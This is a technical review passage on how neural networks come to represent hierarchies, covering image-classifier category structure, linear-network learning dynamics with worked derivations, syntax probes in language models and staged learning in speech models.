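In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained several classifiers on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They sorted the categories into three groups (522 kinds of artefact, 398 kinds of animal and 80 others) and counted an answer as right if it fell in the correct group. Choosing among three groups is easier than choosing among 1,000, so they also scored the networks on random groups of the same sizes. One network, ResNet-50, reached 95% of its best accuracy on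 the real groups after 6 epochs, but needed 64 epochs on the random ones. At the end of training, its answers still fell in the right group more often for the real groups (97.7%) than for the random ones (87.6%), so when it got a picture of an animal wrong, it usually picked another animal.

The researchers also compared distances between categories inside the network with distances in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly over the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then fell. The exact figure depends partly on UMAP, a method they first applied to the network's activity, which redraws distances to suit the local density of points. If training on flat labels continues until the network makes no mistakes on its training pictures, the categories tend to end up equally far apart, with no groups among them. Rumelhart's network keeps its hierarchy to the end,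 probably because its items continue to share answers.

More recent work also finds that classifiers group related categories, at least locally. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that related ImageNet categories form coherent groups and that broad neighbourhoods recur across architectures, though the order of the nearest neighbours varies. In *SEMASIA* (2026), a classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle placed the animals in one cluster and the vehicles in another. A network trained to reconstruct its input did not group them this way, so the grouping depended on the task as well as the pictures. However, the *SEMASIA* evidence comes from one-dimensional plots and shows only a single division.

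The best evidence against a full hierarchy comes from comparisons with people. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, showed people three images and asked which was the odd one out. They then used the distances between vision models' representations of the images to determine each model's choice. When the three images came from broadly different categories, a standard classifier matched the majority of people only 36% of the time (guessing would give 33%). The best of the other models they tested reached 57%, and people agreed with one another 62% of the time. The standard classifier's representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

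This contradicts the ImageNet results less directly than it seems to. A network that correctly identifies a lizard automatically gets "animal" right, even if it places lizards close to cacti. It can therefore tell categories apart while arranging them poorly overall.

Muttenthaler and colleagues improved the arrangement with further training. They fitted a model to human judgements, then used it to generate many similar judgements for other models to learn from. Agreement on the broad comparisons rose to between 66% and 69%, and the lizards moved towards the other animals. The human judgements already reflected the broad categories, so the hierarchy came partly from the training objective, although the team presents it as emerging without explicit training on one.

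Networks may need very little guidance of this kind. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch on ImageNet pictures with as few as eight broad labels. These networks matched human judgements of similarity better than networks trained on all 1,000 categories, and better than much larger models. The choice of labels mattered. When they based the labels on raw pixels, which mostly captured brightness and contrast, the networks' activity resembled that of the brain's visual areas less than an untrained network's did.

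Mehta and Bonner took some of their broad labels from AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1,000 flat categories. They found its main directions of variation and split the pictures at the midpoint of each. The resulting groups overlapped in AlexNet, but a new network trained on four of them separated them clearly. So AlexNet had learned some information about broad groups from flat labels, though it didn't organise the pictures mainly by those groups.

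## Why training separates broad categories before narrow ones

Rumelhart's network separated plants from animals before it separated birds from fish. McClelland and Rogers attributed this order to properties that occur together. Saxe and colleagues made this explanation mathematical. They removed the S-shaped curve from the units, which left a network simple enough to solve exactly, and proved that the table of facts determines when the network learns each distinction.

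### The learning equations

Without the curve, each unit passes on its total unchanged. If x is the input for an item, the hidden layer computes h = W₁x and the output layer computes ŷ = W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. The whole network therefore multiplies x by the single table W₂W₁. A network with no hidden layer could give exactly the same answers, but it would learn them differently.

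After each item, gradient descent changes the weights by

ΔW₁ = λ W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ

ΔW₂ = λ (y − ŷ)hᵀ

where y is the correct list of properties, λ is the step size, and ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns. If λ is small, the weights barely change during one pass through the items. One can then add up the changes for all the items and treat training as continuous:

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(F − W₂W₁C)

τ dW₂/dt = (F − W₂W₁C)W₁ᵀ

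Here t counts passes through the items and τ = 1/λ. F is the sum of yxᵀ over the items, and C is the sum of xxᵀ. With one-hot inputs, F is simply the table of facts, with a row for each property and a column for each item. C has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, which means that the inputs have no similarities of their own. Researchers call such inputs whitened. (Saxe and colleagues use averages instead of sums, which affects only the scale.)

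The expression in brackets is the remaining error. Each layer's change also depends on the other layer's weights, which makes the equations hard to solve in general.

### Four patterns in the table of facts

Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes them manageable. It writes F as a sum of patterns called modes:

F = Σ s u vᵀ

In each mode, v gives every item a value, u gives every property a value, and the singular value s is the strength of the link between them.

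For the canary, salmon, oak and rose, one can find the modes by counting shared properties. The canary has three properties. It shares two of them with the salmon (growing and moving) and one with each plant (growing). Give the animals 1 and the plants −1, and the canary's total is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The salmon's total is also 3, and each plant's is −3. The pattern comes back multiplied by 3, so it is a mode, and its singular value is √3. The other modes follow in the same way:

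| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 = 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 = 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

Principal component analysis first subtracts each property's average over the four items, which removes the mode that they all share. On the same table, it gave strengths of 3, 1 and 1, the squares of the last three singular values.

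### How long each mode takes

Suppose the starting weights are aligned with these modes, so that each mode has its own strength c in the first layer and d in the second. The equations then separate into one pair for each mode:

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

If c and d start equal, they stay equal, and the mode's overall strength a = cd obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Starting from a₀, the solution is

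a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

This is an S-shaped curve, even though the units are linear. While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, and it levels off as it approaches s. The formula assumes that the weights are aligned and equal, which is only roughly true of small random weights, but the modes followed it closely in simulations by Saxe and colleagues.

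The formula also gives the learning time. Let a mode start at a small strength ε, and count it as learned when it reaches s − ε. Writing E for e^(2st/τ), the formula becomes

sE = (s − ε)(E − 1 + s/ε)

Collecting the terms in E gives E = (s − ε)²/ε². Taking logarithms gives t = (τ/s) ln((s − ε)/ε), which for small ε is very nearly

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The logarithm varies little between modes, so the learning time depends mostly on 1/s. With ε = 0.001, the network takes 2.98τ to learn what all four items share, 4.31τ to learn the split between animals and plants, and 6.91τ to learn both finer splits. If the step size is 0.01, these times are 298, 431 and 691 passes through the items.

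An item's coordinate along each mode in the hidden layer is √a times its value in the table above. The hidden layer may rotate these coordinates, but this doesn't affect distances. Once the network has learned the animal–plant split but neither of the finer ones, the distance between the canary and the salmon is 0, and each is 1.32 from both plants. At the end of training, two items in the same kingdom are 1.41 apart, and two in different kingdoms are 1.65 apart.

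In practice, the stages overlap somewhat. With ε = 0.001, the finer splits begin before the animal–plant split has finished, so the distances never quite reach 0 and 1.32. With ε = 10⁻⁹, the distances come very close to those values, because at 8τ the animal–plant mode is 99.8% complete and the finer modes are below 1%.

The final distances pass the three-point test, but they form a shallower tree than the distances in the facts, which are 1.41 and 2. Each layer carries only the square root of a mode's strength, so the broad split is less pronounced in the hidden layer than in the answers.

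### Training without a hidden layer

A network with a single table of weights has no second layer to multiply by, and the strength b of each mode obeys

τ db/dt = s − b

Each mode now approaches its final strength exponentially, and the learning time is τ ln(s/ε), with no division by s. For the four-item table, the times are 7.88τ for what all the items share, 7.46τ for the animal–plant split and 6.91τ for the finer splits. The stronger modes take slightly longer because they have a higher final strength to reach.

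This network starts from almost nothing and has learned about 63% of every mode by time τ. It never goes through a stage where it can tell animals from plants but not canaries from salmon. The facts contain the same hierarchy as before, so the hierarchy alone does not explain why a network learns in stages.

### Errors that come and go

The formulas also predict some of the mistakes a network makes on the way. Its answer for a property is the sum of what the modes contribute. For "salmon can fly", these contributions are:

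| Mode | Contribution when complete |
|---|---|
| What all four share | +0.25 |
| Animals against plants | +0.25 |
| Canary against salmon | −0.5 |

The correct answer is 0, which the network gives at the start and end of training. In between, it learns that one item in four flies, then that one animal in two flies, and only later which animal. If the network learned the modes one at a time, its answer would reach 0.5. With ε = 0.001 the modes overlap, so its answer peaks at about 0.38, around 2.6τ.

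The error over the whole table never rises during this period, because the modes that temporarily make one answer worse improve others by more. The temporary error in that one answer is the same kind of mistake Rumelhart's network made when it assigned leaves to the pine. A network without a hidden layer never makes this mistake, because all its modes advance together and their contributions keep cancelling.

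The stage of training also affects how widely the network generalizes a new fact. Suppose it learns that the canary has a new property, and only the weights from the hidden layer to that property's output unit change. Saxe and colleagues show that the network's output for another item is then the inner product of the two items' hidden patterns, divided by the squared length of the canary's pattern. If the network has learned only what all four items share, the output is 1 for every item. After the animal–plant split, it is 1 for the salmon but 0.21 for each plant. At the end of training, it is 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for each plant. Children's guesses about new properties narrow similarly as they get older.

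### Why the modes follow the branches

Properties that pass down an evolutionary tree produce the same kind of neat modes as the hand-written four-item table. In the tree model mentioned earlier, each property starts as +1 or −1 with equal probability and flips along each branch with a small probability m. The similarity between two items is the average product of their values, which is (1 − 2m)ᵏ when the path between them runs along k branches.

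The split between birds and fish shows why the modes follow the branches. It can be written as a pattern that gives every bird 1, every fish −1 and everything else 0. When the table of similarities is multiplied by this pattern, an oak's total is 0 because it is equally similar to birds and fish. Every bird's total is its similarity to all the birds, including itself, minus its similarity to all the fish. This total is the same for every bird, and every fish has the same total with the opposite sign. The multiplication therefore gives the same pattern multiplied by a constant, which makes the pattern a mode. The argument works at every fork that divides into two equal halves, and a fork with more branches has several such modes.

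For eight items in a tree with three levels of two-way forks and an m of 15%, the constants are 1.50 for the broadest split, 1.01 for the next and 0.51 for the finest. The singular values are proportional to the square roots of these constants, so the network learns the splits from broadest to finest. In large regular trees, the learning time grows exponentially with depth.

Broad categories may not come first if the similarities don't come from this model. People often learn middle-level names such as "bird" before "animal" or "robin", even in experiments that control how often each name occurs. Saxe and colleagues point out that the middle-level split between birds and fish becomes the strongest if their properties are sufficiently opposite. In an evenly branching tree, this requires a bird to be less similar to a fish than to an oak. The distances would then fail the three-point test,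 so this exception can't occur in an ultrametric.

A small category may also be too weak to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of Kₒ objects that tend to share K_f features, hidden in a noisy table of Nₒ objects and N_f features. The features occur with probability p inside the category, and q is the background probability. The network can pick out the category only if

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f) > 1

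Suppose the first fraction is 1 and the table has 1,000 objects and 1,600 features. A category of 40 objects with 40 shared features scores 1.26, so the network partly recovers it. A category of 20 objects with 20 shared features scores 0.32, so the network can't distinguish it from noise.

The modes depend on the whole table, so a single added property can rearrange them. Saxe and colleagues give the canary and the rose a new property, such as "brightly coloured". The animal–plant split keeps its singular value of √3, but the next mode, at 1.36, now groups the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak. The last mode groups the canary with the oak. The salmon's place in the finer groups changes even though its properties do not. The theory guarantees that a network learns the strongest patterns in its facts first, but those patterns form a taxonomy only if the facts are structured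 as one.

### Starting from larger weights

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning (2026)*, an overview of the field, gives two conditions for the modes to separate exactly: whitened inputs and starting weights aligned with the task. The starting weights must also be small for the stages to be distinct. With ε = 0.001, the animal–plant split is half complete at 2.15τ and the finer splits at 3.45τ. With ε = 0.1, these times are 0.81τ and 1.10τ, so the stages nearly merge.

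Large random initial weights can change the outcome of training as well as its timing. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same facts. Two networks that started from small weights ended with nearly identical similarities between items in the hidden layer. Two that started from large weights gave the same correct answers, but their hidden similarities differed from each other and did not match the similarities among the answers. If the items' hidden representations start far apart in random positions, the output weights can learn the facts without those representations moving much. A network can therefore learn every fact in a taxonomy without arranging its hidden layer as a tree.

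Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, found exact solutions for layers of unequal strength. They describe the imbalance with a number, here called β, which is defined by

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = βI

where I is the table with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Training never changes β. When it is 0, the modes grow along S-shaped curves as before. When it is large in either direction, they all approach their final strengths at about the same rate, quickly at first and then more slowly, like the modes of a network without a hidden layer. For each mode, the final squared strength of the first layer is √(s² + β²/4) − β/2, which gives these results for the four living things:

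| β | Distance within a kingdom | Distance across kingdoms | New canary fact applied to salmon | Applied to each plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 4.49 | 4.52 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

A strong first layer (β = −10) leaves all four items almost equally far apart, and the network hardly extends the new fact to the other items. A strong second layer (β = 10) leaves the items close together, but the tree is clear and has nearly the same proportions as in the facts. Dominé and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught trained networks a new feature of one item in a larger hierarchy. Networks with β at 0 or above extended the feature along the hierarchy, while those with a strong first layer did not.

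In these solutions, whether a network learns structured representations depends on the balance between its layers as well as the size of its weights, which complicates the usual advice that small weights produce such representations. A network can learn all its modes at nearly the same speed and still end with a tree-structured representation.

### Inputs with similarities of their own

One-hot inputs simplify the theory, but some photographs are more alike than others, and so are some words. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved a linear network for such inputs. They studied four classes that combine two features, such as shape and colour, and assumed that the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer. Early in training, each pattern grows at a rate proportional to the product of its strengths in the inputs and the targets.

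The four living things fit this scheme, with kingdom as one of the features. In the targets, the squared strength of the animal–plant split is three times that of the finer splits. If the inputs varied more than three times as much along the finer splits as along the animal–plant split, the finer splits would grow faster, and the network would separate canaries from salmon before it separated animals from plants.

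Yang and colleagues were mainly interested in whether a change such as "plant to animal" has the same direction for different items. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between two steps, which is 1 for parallel steps and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its final value is

(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ and ν_y compare an interfering pattern with the wanted one in the inputs and the targets. With one-hot inputs, νₓ is 1. In the four-item table ν_y is 1/3, so the formula gives 0.27 for the steps from oak to canary and from rose to salmon. The final positions calculated earlier give the same figure. But when the network has learned only the animal–plant split, the two steps are exactly parallel. Learning the finer splits pulls them apart.

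A probe for "animal" might transfer to new items better in the middle of training than at the end. Yang and colleagues prove that when the wanted pattern dominates, the alignment rises above its final value and then falls, and that smaller starting weights bring the peak closer to 1. When they trained small image networks on pictures of coloured shapes, larger starting weights also gave a lower peak.

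### Networks with nonlinear units

Networks in everyday use aren't linear. Their units often apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative totals with 0. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, ReLU makes the final alignment depend more on the inputs and less on the targets, so an account based only on the table of facts becomes less reliable.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, extended the theory to a task much like Rumelhart's. The input specifies an item and one of three contexts. Some of the item's properties apply in every context and others in only one, and the properties mostly follow a hierarchy. The researchers found a linear network with switchable pathways that reproduces the ReLU network's outputs throughout training, so the linear network's equations describe both. Each of the three context-specific pathways is active in two contexts rather than one, and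 the pathways cancel one another's errors. The analysis still assumes that the weights align with the modes of the data.

Other extensions describe only how training begins. When all the weights are tiny, the network's outputs are near zero and the gradient is weak, so training stalls near a saddle point. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long a network with smooth units takes to leave it. If two layers start small, the delay grows as ln(1/ε), as in the linear theory, where ε is here the scale of the weights in those layers. If r ≥ 3 layers start small, the delay grows much faster, as 1/ε^(r−2). *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that in the best direction for escaping this point, one pattern dominates the weights more strongly in deeper layers.

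Rawal and DeWeese also found that when a network has only one output, all the features of its target begin to grow together. This agrees with the linear theory, because a table with a single property has only one mode. Learning in stages from broad to narrow requires many overlapping properties.

Stages can also arise for a reason unrelated to categories. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) compares several kinds of network that learn in bursts separated by plateaus. In linear networks, the stages come from gaps between singular values. If the second singular value is half the first and the weights start at about 0.0001, the weights for the second are still only about 0.01 when those for the first reach 1. In simplified versions of the attention layers used in transformers, the stages come instead from chance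 differences between units at the start of training. Steps in a language model's training curve are therefore poor evidence that the model is learning broad categories before narrow ones.

### A training method that reverses the order

Even in a linear network with small starting weights and hierarchical facts, the order in which categories separate depends on the training method. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, rescales each update to a table of weights so that every pattern in the update has about the same strength. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed a simplified version in linear networks and found that all the modes grow at the same speed. Each mode stops growing when it reaches its final strength s, after a time proportional to √s.

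For the four living things, the network finishes learning the finer splits first. The animal–plant split takes 1.32 times as long to learn, and what all four items share takes 1.63 times as long. If the modes start equally small, the four items stay equally far apart in the hidden layer until the finer splits are complete. The tree appears only after that, while the animal–plant split continues to grow.

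When training doesn't follow the usual order, a network may also be less likely to find structure that different tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between seven input sources and seven output sources that all used the same rule, showing it only 14 of the 49 pairings. With ordinary gradient descent, the network also handled the other 35. With simplified Muon, it learned the 14 pairings equally well but failed on the rest. The task contains no taxonomy, so the experiment doesn't show whether Muon weakens the hierarchies that language models learn.

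## Sentence structure in networks trained on word sequences

A network that processes sentences can't store a single tree in its weights, as Rumelhart's network did, because each sentence has its own tree. It receives the words in sequence, with little to indicate which ones belong together.

### Predicting the next word

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small network to read sentences one word at a time and predict the next word. Its memory was a set of context units, which held a copy of the hidden layer's previous activity and fed it back in with the new word. Networks with this kind of loop are called recurrent. The hidden layer's activity reflected the current word and, more faintly, the words before it.

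Elman trained a network to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", which a program generated from 29 words and 15 templates. Each word was a one-hot vector, and the sentences ran together without breaks. Several breakable objects could follow "smash", so Elman compared the network's outputs with how often each word came next. After six passes through the data, the two sets of numbers had an average cosine of 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

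Elman then averaged the hidden patterns that each word had produced across contexts, and clustered the 29 averages. The resulting tree separated verbs from nouns. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the inanimate ones into groups such as food and breakable things. The network had received only word order. However, the templates specified slots such as "human noun" and "food noun", so a person had already sorted the words, much as Quillian's tree had sorted Rumelhart's facts.

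The averaging also raises a problem, which Elman reports in a footnote and credits to Tony Plate. Nouns of one class tend to follow the same words, and the hidden pattern carries traces of those words, so the nouns' averaged patterns would look alike even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman recommends checking the result by clustering the patterns for single occurrences.

Another of Elman's tests shows how much context can contribute. Elman replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", and ran new sentences through the network without further training. "Zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. Training had never adjusted the weights from zog's input unit to suit the word, so its position must have come from the surrounding words. Elman compares this to how people guess at an unfamiliar word, which seems reasonable, but the result also makes Plate's warning more serious.

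The structure described so far is a taxonomy of words. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a network on sentences with clauses inside them. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the verb "feed" has to agree with "boys", although a singular noun and its verb come in between. After "chases", the network correctly predicted a plural verb. "Chases" normally needs an object after it, but "boys" already fills that role here, and the network correctly predicted a verb rather than a noun.

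PCA showed how the network did this. One component of the 70 hidden units' activity recorded whether the main subject was singular or plural. When one sentence had a singular main subject and another had a plural one, the component's values stayed different throughout the relative clause and converged after the main verb. Along two other components, activity followed roughly the same path during a relative clause as during a main clause, but shifted to one side, and it shifted further during a clause inside that clause. This shift gave the network an implicit record of depth. The record became unreliable after about three levels, whereas a program that stores each unfinished clause as a separate item can go as deep as its memory allows.

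The network failed when training included the full range of complex sentences from the start, but succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in steps to 75%.

### Reading a parse tree from distances

Later networks are too large to inspect one component at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole sentence trees in ELMo and BERT. They used dependency trees, which link words directly. In "the canary that the cats chased sings", "sings" links to "canary", "canary" to "chased", and "chased" to "cats". So "canary" is one link from "sings", and "cats" is three.

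The probe is a single table of weights, B, chosen so that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the model's vectors for two words and d(i, j) is the number of links between them. The same B has to work for every sentence. Training adjusts B to reduce the total difference between the two sides on sentences that linguists have annotated, and leaves the language model unchanged.

The distance is squared because distances in flat space can't exactly match the path lengths in every tree, but squared distances can. One way to match them is to give each link its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and to move one unit in that direction to cross the link. Two words three links apart then differ by one unit in each of three directions, so their squared distance is 3.

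*Derivational Probing* (2025) explains that one builds a tree from the predicted distances by starting with any word and repeatedly attaching the remaining word closest to the tree. The usual score is the percentage of correct links, ignoring direction. Linking each word to the next gets three of the six links right in the canary sentence and scored 48.9% on Hewitt and Manning's English test set. The probe scored 59.8% on a recurrent network with random weights, 77.0% on ELMo and 82.5% on BERT. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between the random and trained networks still matters because only training can explain it.

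Because the probe learns from annotated trees, researchers dispute how much of the score comes from the probe itself. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared it with an equally simple parser (a program that finds grammatical trees) that used the same vectors. The parser found more correct links in seven of nine languages, but the probe did better on a measure that compares distances. Both results suggest that grammatical structure is easy to extract from the vectors. They give less support to the idea that the model stores this structure as squared distances.

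The distance between two linked words doesn't show which one depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth in the tree. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2024) note that distance also doesn't distinguish types of link, such as subject and object. They extend the probe to predict both type and direction.

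### Two rules for asking a question

A model could contain a readable tree and still not use it. Forming questions in English can test which rule a network follows. "My walrus does move" becomes a question when "does" moves to the front. If a sentence has two auxiliary verbs, a hierarchical rule moves the one in the main clause, while a linear rule moves whichever comes first.

The two rules often produce the same question. For "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", both move "does" to the front. For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" If a network is trained only on questions where the rules give the same result, its answers for sentences where they differ show which rule it has learned. The first word is enough to distinguish the rules, so the score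 can be the percentage of questions that begin with the correct word. A network that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

Linguists have argued about this example for decades. Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear the sentences that would show which rule is right, yet all learn the hierarchical one. He concluded that they are born with a bias towards it. Critics dispute both the claim about what children hear and the conclusion.

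McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested which network designs have such a bias. Their networks read a whole sentence and then wrote either a copy or a question. Sentences like the decisive one appeared in training, but only for copying. A second task was to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb should be "swims" if it agrees with its subject, but "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. These are median scores for 100 networks of each kind, with 100% again meaning the hierarchical rule:

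| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 1% | 4% |
| Recurrent, with brackets in the text marking the tree | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-structured, with wrong trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-structured, with correct trees | 99% | 94% |

The tree-structured networks combined words in the order given by a parse tree, which is about the most direct way to build in a hierarchy. They could still learn the linear rule, and did so perfectly when McCoy and colleagues trained them on questions that followed it. The correct trees gave the networks a preference for the hierarchical rule, but clear evidence could override it.

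Some ordinary recurrent networks also favoured the hierarchical rule on questions. One design with attention, a mechanism that lets a network look back at earlier words, had a median score of 78%. But none of the ordinary designs got above 4% on tense, so their success on questions probably reflected details of that task. Chance also had a large effect, since networks of one design that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the examples scored from 17% to 90%.

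McCoy and colleagues concluded that a learner may need syntactic structure in its architecture to generalise as people do, at least if it has only text to learn from. A year later, Petty and Frank (2021) reported in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* that transformers fail in the same way.

### Longer training or a different objective

Two later papers overturned the result for transformers but explained it differently. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, argued that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon, once their networks did well on sentences like those in the training set. Murty and colleagues trained theirs for 300,000 steps. Average accuracy on the decisive questions rose from under 40% at the usual stopping point to a little under 90%, and accuracy on the tense task rose from under 50% to a little under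 80%. They call this late improvement structural grokking.

Depth mattered too. Most transformers with an intermediate number of layers succeeded, but very shallow and very deep ones rarely did. The researchers measured how closely a tree-structured network could imitate each transformer's internal computation, and found that transformers of the best depth were the most tree-like. Yet in every transformer, including those that failed, the closest matching trees became more like the correct parse trees during training. So finding the right tree inside a network doesn't show that the network will apply it to a new kind of sentence.

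Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, pointed out that the training objectives also differed. The networks that failed had learned only to produce the output, while Murty and colleagues' transformers had learned to predict every word, including those of the original statement. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, and predicting every word was the only one that led to strong hierarchical generalisation on all of them. Even with that objective, average accuracy was only about 75% on English questions and on tense, because some runs reached 100% and others did much worse.

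The two groups do disagree about the earlier failures, and the evidence favours Ahuja and colleagues on the main point. They trained networks on each objective for as long as Murty and colleagues had, and tried networks of 2 to 16 layers. On English questions, the best alternative objective averaged 60%, against 76% for predicting every word. That alternative was close to ordinary word prediction, and it did as well as predicting every word on German questions and another task. But stopping early would still have hidden much of the success, because networks trained to predict every word also learned the hierarchical rule late. Ahuja and colleagues don't explain the delay.

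They also retrained a recurrent network of the type that had scored 1% in McCoy and colleagues' experiments. It generalised hierarchically when trained to predict every word, but not when trained only to produce the output. A tree-shaped architecture is therefore one way to get the hierarchical rule, but it isn't necessary.

The successful transformers still contained the linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues searched for sets of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words, that would follow one rule if the other heads were switched off. Early in one run, when the full network scored 30% on the decisive questions, one set of heads scored 100% and another 0%. The search could find both kinds of set through most of training. It used 100 of the decisive questions, but it failed on networks with random weights, which suggests that it didn't create the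 rules it found. When the researchers added 10,000 questions that only the hierarchical rule could explain to the training data, they could no longer find a set of heads that followed the linear rule.

Why would predicting every word favour a hierarchy? Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical grammar is the simplest account of the sentences as a whole, even if the linear rule is simpler for one verb. They wrote a grammar of each kind for verb agreement and scored them on how few choices it takes to specify the grammar and how well it fits the data. These are the logarithms of the probabilities for 120 sentence patterns, so numbers closer to zero are better:

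| Grammar | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |

The linear grammar fits slightly better but needs 63 rules, compared with 38 for the hierarchical grammar, because it can't reuse a description of a phrase wherever the phrase occurs. Transformers trained on sentences with these patterns produced the hierarchical form of the main verb almost every time. With only 12 patterns, a crude grammar that lets any type of word follow any other had the best total, and transformers scored about 50%, favoring neither rule.

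Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that two data sets can only establish a correlation. Still, the result resembles the one for taxonomies, in that the hierarchy wasn't built into the architecture and the network learned it only when the data favored it strongly enough.

In *How transformers learn structured data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on artificial sequences generated by trees. The transformers first used relations between nearby symbols, then relations over longer distances, which correspond to higher levels of the tree. They therefore learned the hierarchy from the bottom up, whereas Rumelhart's network learned it from the top down.

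### Sounds, words and sentences during training

In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence on when networks trained on real language acquire such structure. They applied the structural probe to three kinds of distance, counting links between words in a sentence's dependency tree, links between nouns in WordNet, and differences in how the mouth produces vowels. They scored the probe by the rank correlation between true and predicted distances on material not used to train the probe.

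| Model | Learned from | Sentence trees | Noun categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec 2.0 (94 million weights) | English speech | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Pythia (1.4 billion) | Text | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | Text | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The speech model learns by filling in hidden stretches of a recording, without any text. It scored 0.75 on vowels, up from 0.2 before training.

Speech models trained on music or environmental sounds also had fairly high sentence scores, because words that are close together in a sentence are often close together in its tree. A high score alone is therefore limited evidence that a model has learned grammar, so Orhan and colleagues also compared each model's distances with those in a plain chain of neighbouring words. The models trained on music, environmental sounds or French speech matched the chain about as well as the tree. Those trained on English speech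 matched the tree better, which is good evidence that they had learned some English grammar from sound alone.

Some evidence also comes from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) averaged the model's vectors for sentences with the same grammatical structure. Subtracting this average from another sentence's vector strongly affected that vector's similarity to those of sentences with a matching structure. This method doesn't require training a probe on annotated trees. But sentences with the same structure may also share features such as length, so the average could contain more than grammar.

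Orhan and colleagues then tracked the speech model through training. Vowel structure appeared first, then a weak form of the noun categories, then sentence structure, and each stage needed roughly ten times as much data as the one before. The middle stage is doubtful because a model trained on French speech scored 0.126 on the English noun categories, close to the 0.147 of an English model of the same size. Most of the score therefore probably comes from the sound of the words. "Dog" and "hunting dog", for instance, sound alike and are also close in WordNet. The researchers leave open whether word meaning or syntax comes first.

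The evidence that networks learn speech sounds before words is stronger. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) describes models trained on speech alone or on speech with pictures. Whatever the balance between the two kinds of training, the models learned to distinguish speech sounds first, then words, and only later to match words to things.

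Within the noun categories, Orhan and colleagues looked for the broad-to-narrow order that Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts, but didn't find it. The main groups of mammals, such as primates and rodents, did not separate before dogs and cats did. This is weaker evidence against the theory than the same result from a text model would be, because the test seems to have used the speech model, which had learned little about what nouns mean.

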